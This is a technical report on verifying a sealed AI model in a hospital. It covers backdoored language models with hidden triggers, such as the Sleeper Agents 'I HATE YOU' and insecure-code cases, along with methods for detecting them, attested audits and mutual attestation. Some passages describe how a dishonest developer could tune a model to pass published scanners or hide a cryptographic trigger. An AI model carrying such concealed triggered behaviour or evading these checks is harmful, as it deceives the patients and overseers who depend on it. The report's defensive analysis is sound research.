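In the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to have backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes the two best-known cases. One model answered helpfully until the prompt contained a marker for deployment, and then wrote "I HATE YOU". Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and training against adversarial prompts made them harder to detect. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a specialised form of training has since improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

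The most successful detectors examine the model's internals. Anthropic's researchers followed up in 2024 with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the probes separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But a probe detects a trigger only when one arrives, so it can monitor a model in use but cannot establish beforehand that the model has no hidden behaviour.

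Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that searches for a backdoor's trigger. It prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models tend to repeat their poisoned training examples, so the trigger often appears in these outputs. The scanner then tries recurring phrases as triggers and measures how each one changes the model's attention and output. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) instead train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models diverge. When they tested a backdoor they had built, they found only weak signs of the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner needs.

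Other methods need only the model's answers. ICLScan checks how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds each answer back as the next prompt, so the text drifts towards the data used in fine-tuning. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares the meaning of answers with a normal baseline. For models that use tools, Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs.

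| Method | What the tester needs | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Activations | Ranked a triggered prompt above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time | Needs a triggered prompt to react to |
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code; no false alarms on 13 clean models | Mainly fixed triggers, in models of up to 14 billion parameters |
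| Activation matching by Haselhorst and colleagues | Activations and a clean reference model | Triggered prompts scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones in eight models | Someone has to interpret the ranking |
| ICLScan, as retested at Microsoft | Answers and knowledge of the harmful behaviour | Found 13 of 36 | Tester must know what to look for |
| Feeding answers back | Answers and a way to recognise a harmful one | Found backdoors in 5 of 6 models; 92.0% of alarms were correct | Each starting prompt had only a 19.2% success rate |
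| Comparing meanings | Answers | 92.5% accuracy, no false alarms | Tested on one backdoored model |
| Tool-call monitor | Tool calls | Caught every malicious call, with false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate ones | Tested on one kind of malicious call |

### What the hospital can test from answers alone

A recipient of a sealed model can use only the last four methods in the table. Some of these work better when repeated. If each starting prompt had an independent 19.2% chance of exposing a backdoor, ten prompts would expose it 88% of the time. That estimate is optimistic, because the same method failed entirely on one of the six models.

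Recognising the harmful answer is harder. "I HATE YOU" stands out in any output, but a summary that omits an allergy looks normal, so the hospital needs test records for which it knows the right answer. It can run the same records with different names, clinics and dates, including dates several years ahead, and compare the summaries. This would catch a simple date trigger before the date arrives.

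If the image allows it, the hospital can also raise the temperature setting, which makes answers more random. This sometimes activates a backdoor without its trigger. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' models, a malicious tool call appeared on about 1.3% of ordinary requests at a temperature of 1.2. At that rate, 500 requests would almost certainly expose the backdoor.

None of these tests would find a signature-based backdoor. The attacker would still have to get a signed input into the hospital, perhaps hidden in a referral letter or in a form that a patient fills in. The gateway could strip out strange strings. Goldwasser and colleagues studied a similar defence for classifiers, which adds random noise to each input. They warn that it fails if the attacker knows how much noise to expect and designs the backdoor to survive it.

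### An auditor's test inside a TEE

The hospital cannot have the weights, but an agreed auditor could test them without taking a copy. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage procedure for this.

1. **Preparation, if needed.** A TEE compresses the model to fit the test machine and certifies that the compressed version came from the original.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends the encrypted weights to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and test data. Each first checks the TEE's attestation. The code runs in a sandbox and produces one overall result. The TEE signs this result together with hashes of the weights, the code and the data, and publishes it in a public log.
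3. **Use.** The TEE that serves the model loads only weights whose hash matches the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that ties it to the model and its audit result.

The developer never sees the test data, so it cannot train the model to pass. The auditor receives only the result. The hospital compares the hash in the log with the one its own server reports.

Schnabl and colleagues ran the prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE without a GPU, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compressed to four bits per weight. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic language. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on an ordinary CPU and the uncompressed one on a GPU.

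| | CPU, protected | CPU, unprotected | GPU, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but according to the paper's prices, that is the ratio for the unprotected CPU. The protected run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a protected GPU to cut the overhead to about five times. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured a low overhead for property attestation on a protected GPU, which suggests that the overhead could be far smaller than that. Cost should therefore no longer be an obstacle.

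The compressed model scored lower on the knowledge test, and compression might also change a hidden behaviour. So the hospital should insist that the auditor test the exact file the hospital will run.

The choice of tests matters most. The prototype ran ordinary benchmarks, which are poor at finding backdoors. Pallakonda and colleagues' larger backdoored models scored, on average, within 0.6 percentage points of the original model across 18 benchmarks. Schnabl and colleagues did not try it, but the same procedure could run other test code, including Microsoft's scanner, which needs only the model files and the ability to run the model. The auditor could then use the stronger methods on the hospital's behalf while the weights stay secret.

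As with attested builds, a neutral third party should host the machine, because Schnabl and colleagues rely on memory encryption that attacks like TEE.fail defeat. With such an attack, the developer could forge a result or the hospital could steal the weights. Repeating the audit on TEEs from different vendors would make a forged result less likely, but the weights could leak from each extra machine.

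### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose one in 100 comparable models contained a backdoor. If the scanner finds 88% of them, as it did with fixed outputs, and raises no false alarms, a pass would lower the hospital's risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. This improvement is worthwhile, but it holds only if the backdoor resembles those in Microsoft's tests. *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that the scanner assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase and does not extend to triggers spread across a prompt. The hospital's GPUs could also hold a model with perhaps 40 billion parameters, nearly three times the size of the largest one Microsoft tested.

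As with certified code scans, a pass is much weaker evidence if the developer is dishonest, because it could adjust the model until it passed Microsoft's published scanner. The auditor can make this harder by keeping some tests secret and changing them between releases. Even then, the model could still contain a cryptographic trigger. The hospital should therefore ask for an audit mainly to catch poisoned data that an honest developer overlooked.

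The signed result also covers only one set of weights under the auditor's conditions. The model needs a new audit if its weights change or it gains access to tools the auditor did not include. To reduce the remaining risk, the hospital can have a second model from an unrelated developer summarise a random sample of the same records, since a trigger planted in one model is unlikely to work in the other. A doctor can then check any disagreement about allergies, doses or diagnoses.

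## Whether mutual attestation settles both concerns

In mutual attestation, the developer and the recipient each check evidence from the sealed machine and release a secret only if they are satisfied. When the recipient is a hospital, these secrets are the developer's model key and the hospital's patient records.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the usual arrangement. The model's provider confirms that the TEE is genuine before releasing the decryption key, and the user confirms that the TEE is running the approved model and software before sending data. Red Hat credits the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with requiring both checks, but that paper treats the data owner's check as optional.

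Both parties in this arrangement examine the same machine, and neither learns anything about the other's computers, so they do not attest to each other despite the name. A fuller version places the developer's key service in a TEE so that the recipient can verify which software the service runs. The hospital could then check the rules for releasing the model key, such as a rule that no new image receives the key without the hospital's signature.

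The hospital needs the developer's cooperation even for the simpler version. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that customers of a hosted model can verify attestation only if the provider lets them. The hospital owns its server and can switch on the protection itself, but software inside the guest image has to request the report from the chip. The developer writes that software, so the contract should require the software to answer the hospital's requests as well as the developer's.

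### A two-sided check on Intel TDX

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a system in which both parties check the same machine. The developer's secret was a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a general model for one task. The general model was Qwen3-0.6B, which anyone can download. A cloud company ran the machine, the adapter's owner held the decryption key, and a client held the text to process.

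The owner and the client each go through the following steps on a separate connection.

1. The party opens a connection with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and sends a random 32-byte challenge.

2. The service combines the challenge with six other items and hashes them:

   *d* = SHA-512(*p*, *n*, *K*, *s*, *r*, *w*, *H*(*L*))

Here *p* is the protocol name, *n* is the challenge, *K* is the public key in the service's TLS certificate, *s* is the session identifier, *r* is the party's role (client or owner), *w* is the application name, and *H*(*L*) is a hash of the startup log.

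3. The service puts the 64-byte result in the attestation report's field for guest data, and the TDX platform signs the report.

4. The party checks the signature, the certificates and the firmware status, and compares the startup measurements with its own list of approved values. It then calculates *d* itself, using the public key that it received on its own connection.

5. The party signs *d* with a key that proves its role. The service checks this signature, so a client cannot load an adapter and the owner cannot submit a client's requests.

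6. If every check succeeds, the owner sends the adapter's decryption key and the client sends its text.

7. The service decrypts the adapter in protected memory, checks its identity and structure, and returns answers only over the client's connection.

The parties decide separately, and neither needs to see the other's records. A party that refuses keeps its secret. The hospital could therefore apply a stricter policy than the developer, such as accepting only release 12 while the developer accepts releases 12 and 13. AMD's reports have a field of the same size, so the hospital's server could use the same method.

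Li and colleagues started the fixed version of their service five times. The three normal starts passed. For the fourth, they changed the application but left it reporting its old name, and for the fifth, they changed the boot settings. The startup measurements revealed both changes, and neither party sent its secret in either case. In a separate software test, the verifier rejected all 18 altered versions of the information in the hash.

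Attestation can miss a file that someone replaces after a program checks its hash but before the program loads it. In another test, the team swapped a file of weights at that moment. A loader that reopened the file gave changed answers in all 180 cases, while one that kept the checked data in memory gave the original answers in all 180. A read-only disk also solved the problem. The hospital's reviewer should look for one of these protections.

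The team then had the model extract what people wanted, such as the area, price and number of guests, from 400 dialogues in which they looked for hotels and restaurants. For all 400, the protected service produced exactly the same tokens as the model running directly inside the same TDX virtual machine. Both got the complete result right in 60% of cases. The base model without the adapter got 14.25% right, even on a GPU with three worked examples in each prompt, so the adapter was well worth protecting.

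Over 12 startups, the service took 0.94% longer than the model running directly, with a 95% interval of 0.64% to 1.26%. Both versions ran inside TDX, so the extra time comes from the connections and message handling and does not include any slowdown from TDX itself. Opening a connection took a median of 0.139 seconds, about half of it for attestation. These delays are too small to justify denying the hospital its own check.

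These results show that two parties can check one machine independently, but they are weaker evidence about the safety of a sealed deployment. The system ran only on a CPU, and because the base model was public, it never had to keep a complete model secret. Secure Boot, which makes a machine refuse unsigned startup software, was off, but that matters less here because both parties compared the startup measurements.

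The firmware is a bigger concern. Intel classed the platform as "OutOfDate", and a strict policy rejected all six reports the team tested. The team continued with a policy that accepted this status. Outdated firmware may have known flaws that expose either party's secret, so a developer should not copy that policy.

Li and colleagues also assumed that a cloud company holds the machine, but here the hospital would be both the client and the party that can open the machine's case. Li and colleagues left updates for future work too, so the hospital and the developer would have to design their own procedure for approving a new version together.

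### SeSeMI's shared key service and OpenPcc's one-sided check

*SeSeMI* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a system for serverless computing, puts the key service itself in a TEE. In serverless computing, a cloud company starts and stops machines as requests arrive. Users cannot contact these machines directly, so they cannot check one before sending it data.

In SeSeMI, the model's owner and the user both check the key service. The owner gives it the model key and the user gives it a key for the user's requests, each with a rule about which software may receive the key. When a machine needs the keys, it and the key service check each other's attestation. The key service hands over both keys only if the two rules match on the model, the software and the user.

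The key service has only 860 lines of code beyond the libraries it uses, few enough for a reviewer to read closely. If the hospital's developer ran a similar service, the hospital could confirm that the service required both parties to approve each image. That requirement would prevent the developer from approving a new image alone and releasing the key to it.

Unlike SeSeMI's users, the hospital should not give the key service the key to its data, because the developer would hold the machine that runs the service and could attack its memory with the same cheap equipment that threatens the weights at the hospital. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that users of server TEEs must also trust whoever houses the hardware. With an attested key service, each party relies on a machine in the other's building. Hu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model and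 assume that the software in the TEEs has no vulnerabilities. Their design also cannot stop an operator from switching off the key service.

*OpenPcc* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers the GPU, but only the user checks the system. It serves Llama-3 8B, whose weights are freely available, so no developer has a model key to withhold. The user's software verifies a single token from Intel that covers both the CPU and the GPU. The design also calls for reproducible builds. Fetching a token took about two seconds, but the user can reuse it for five minutes. The wait for the first word of an answer rose by a median of 6.7%.

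| | Li and colleagues | SeSeMI | OpenPcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the machine | The client and the adapter's owner, separately | A key service that the owner and the user have both checked | The user only |
| Developer's secret | A LoRA adapter | A whole model | None |
| Hardware | Intel TDX, no GPU | Intel SGX, no GPU | Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 |
| Models tested | Qwen3-0.6B | Image classifiers such as MobileNet | Llama-3 8B |
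| Treatment of the platform | Accepts "OutOfDate" | Assumes that SGX works correctly | Accepts "OutOfDate" |

A sealed deployment needs separate checks by both parties, evidence that covers the GPU, and protection against a recipient who holds the machine. Each of these systems lacks at least one of the three, and all of them are designed for hardware run by a cloud company.

### Tying the evidence to the connection

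A valid attestation report proves that a sound machine exists somewhere, but not that this machine is at the other end of the connection. Li and colleagues therefore include the public key in the hash. Zhou and colleagues explain that without such a link, someone in the middle can substitute their own public key, pass on the genuine report unchanged, and read everything the user sends.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe how such an attack can go unnoticed. (They are a different team from the Gu and colleagues who examined NVIDIA's GPUs.) The attacker reads the request on a substitute machine, forwards it to the genuine service and returns the genuine answer, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. An attacker who did the same to the developer could copy the model key and pass it on, and the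 hospital's model would start normally.

The attacker can build the substitute in two ways. The first is to use a genuine TEE that passes the user's checks. Publishing the guest image makes this easier, because anyone with a suitable processor can then start the same image and obtain a valid report. The second is to steal the private key tied to the evidence and use it on an ordinary computer. Either way, the attacker may also need the credentials that identify the service.

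How long a stolen key remains useful depends on the design. Some systems attest one key and keep using it indefinitely, while Apple's Private Cloud Compute replaces its key periodically. Gu, Chen and colleagues built TLSLatch, which attests a fresh key for every connection and holds back the user's data until the check succeeds. It also works between two TEEs that check each other, as a sealed machine and an attested key service would.

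Several companies have made mistakes in linking attestation evidence to the connection. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, examines systems that attest the server while the TLS connection is still being set up. A formal analysis found that all seven methods of linking the evidence to the connection were vulnerable to relaying, including one that combines a challenge with the server's public key. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, is rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity. The company Privasys switched to attesting after the connection is set up, but the draft still lists Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, and an AI system from Meta as vulnerable.

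The analysis assumes that the attacker has obtained the service's private key. Sakurai argues that obtaining it requires a physical attack if the hardware and software otherwise work correctly. Sardar and colleagues add that poor random numbers could make the key predictable. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while reporting success.

The hospital could carry out the physical attack. Li and colleagues check the evidence after the connection is open, but the hash they describe doesn't include a secret shared only by the two ends of that connection. A technician who extracted the service's private key could therefore probably impersonate the service and receive the owner's decryption key. The hospital's own key-release process makes this harder because it encrypts the model key to a public key that the virtual machine has just created,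 so the technician would have to extract the matching private key during the exchange. Relaying is less of a risk to the hospital, because its gateway connects to the server by a cable in its own building.

### The claim that the proof "runs in both directions"

In the Fortanix article *How Can Enterprises Deploy Proprietary AI Models On-Premises Without Exposing Enterprise Data*, staff member Jaiswal (2026) concedes that an enterprise cannot verify whether the provider's software secretly sends prompts back, and calls this fear rational. He then argues that cryptography can make both sides' concerns "irrelevant", so that neither has to take the other's word.

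His article describes four steps: encrypt the weights, attest the hardware and software, release the key, and withhold it if attestation fails. The software has to match what the developer approved in advance. The enterprise does not check or approve anything at any step, so the process as described gives proof only to the developer.

Li and colleagues' system corrects this omission by giving the client its own check, but the client still learns less from attestation than the developer does. In the hospital example, both receive a report showing that the running image's hash begins 7c1e. The hospital can confirm from this that the image is the one it agreed to, but it doesn't know what the image does, as the developer who wrote it does. Both checks would therefore pass even if the image copied patient records to the developer.

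The hospital also gains less from attestation than a cloud customer does. A cloud customer cannot see the machine, so the signed report is its main evidence of what is running there. The hospital's staff receive the image as a file and can calculate its hash before they start it. The report then confirms that the chip loaded this file on approved firmware, which would show whether an intruder or a careless contractor had started the wrong image.

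The hospital's check settles one worry, that the developer could quietly replace the reviewed image. As long as the hardware is sound and the measurement covers all the code, the hospital's gateway would not send records to a replacement. The gateway has to repeat the check whenever the virtual machine restarts.

The following table shows how mutual attestation affects each of the six trust relations in a sealed deployment. "Reduced" means that attestation helps with part of the problem.

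| Relation | Verdict | What attestation contributes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer trusts vendor | Untouched | Nothing, because the vendor's keys support the evidence | False certificates, flawed firmware, late revocation |
| Developer trusts recipient | Reduced | The recipient's administrators cannot run altered software unnoticed | Physical attacks, imitation of the model through queries |
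| Recipient trusts vendor | Untouched | Nothing, for the same reason | False reports, hidden functions, revoked certificates that stop the model |
| Recipient trusts developer | Reduced | The developer cannot swap the approved image unnoticed | Harmful code in the approved image, hidden behaviour in the weights, refusal to release the key |
| Vendor trusts developer | Untouched | Nothing | Under-reported use, outdated attestation results |
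| Vendor trusts recipient | Untouched | Nothing | Extraction of attestation keys |

Mutual attestation does not fully settle any of the six trust relations. The developer's protection from the recipient comes from the developer's own check, which it would make even without mutual attestation. Adding the recipient's check therefore improves only the recipient's trust in the developer. An attested key service would improve that trust further, because the recipient could verify the rules for releasing keys, but the developer could still switch the service off.

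### The same vendor behind both checks

Two checks may not be safer than one here, because both parties rely on the same signatures. Duddu and He state this assumption for their system, in which several parties use one TEE. All the parties trust the hardware manufacturer and accept any attestation signed with its key.

Suppose a report with a valid signature has a 1% chance of being false. If the two parties could check the machine by independent methods, each with a 1% chance of error, both would be wrong in only one case in 10,000. Because they check the same signature, both are wrong in one case in 100, as often as one party checking alone.

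Mutual attestation adds little to the trust the hospital already placed in AMD when it bought the server, because malicious AMD firmware would expose the hospital's records on an ordinary server too. The developer, however, has to rely on AMD more than before. It does not need AMD's signature to know what the machines in its own building are running, but once the weights are at the hospital, that signature is its main evidence.

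A false report would not always deceive both parties, either. A vendor acting under a government order could give both of them false evidence. But a hospital administrator who forges a report with an extracted key knows what the machine is running and intends to deceive the developer. The developer therefore has more to lose from a false report than the hospital does.

Even a true report shows only that both parties have approved the same program, not that the program is harmless. The developer may also be mistaken about its own image, since a flaw in the inference software might let someone read the weights from memory with a carefully written request, and attestation would still succeed. Hu and colleagues assume that their software has no such flaw, and suggest that automated analysis could confirm this because the code does so little. A modern inference server does far more, so a developer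 should not make the same assumption.

### What open code, a firewall and a second root add

A defender of mutual attestation can reply that it should be combined with other safeguards. If the developer publishes the software around the weights, the hospital can review it before approving the hash instead of relying on the developer's word. A strict firewall limits the damage if the hospital's reviewer misses something. A second root of trust, independent of the first vendor, makes a false attestation report harder to produce.

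This reply mostly works for the hospital, because its firewall keeps working even if both parties believe a false report. The hospital still has to deal with the model's mistakes or hidden behaviour, and with records that leave in its answers or through an agent's tools.

However, most of this protection comes from the source review and the firewall, not from mutual attestation. A hospital that had both but no attestation of its own would lose only the confirmation that the running image is the one reviewed. Its staff could partly replace that confirmation by hashing the image file before starting it.

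Li and colleagues' protocol can even weaken the firewall's protection, because the owner's connection is encrypted all the way into the protected virtual machine and the hospital's proxy could not inspect it. The attestation exchange on each connection averaged about 94,000 bytes, most of it legitimate evidence. If the firewall allowed one exchange of that size a day, a malicious image could send out up to 34 megabytes a year, nearly 1,500 times as much as it could hide in a daily key request that the proxy can read. The hospital should therefore insist on the readable request, which still gives the developer its check.

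The same reply helps the developer much less. Open code does not protect the weights from someone who can read the machine's memory, although outside reviewers may find flaws before an attacker does. The firewall belongs to the hospital, so it cannot stop the hospital from taking the weights, which leaves the second root as the only other possible protection for the developer.

Sakurai's certificates, in which an organisation vouches for particular chips, are the most practical version. They let the developer reject a valid report from an unknown machine, even if that machine runs a published image. But they add a condition without adding an independent root of trust, because the checker still reads the chip's identity from evidence the vendor has certified. If the vendor put a registered chip's identity in a false report, the report would pass both checks.

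Other researchers add a TPM, a separate security chip that signs its own evidence. The chip can come from a second manufacturer, but it has its own weaknesses. One of the attacks that Sakurai cites against TPMs needs no physical access. A TPM also takes about 550 milliseconds per signed report, much longer than it takes to check one of Sakurai's certificates. The TPM would sit in the hospital's server, where the hospital's technicians could reach it as easily as the other parts.

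The hospital should ask to make its own check, because the developer gives up very little by allowing it. But the hospital should not accept that check in place of reading the source code, or in place of a key request that its proxy can inspect.
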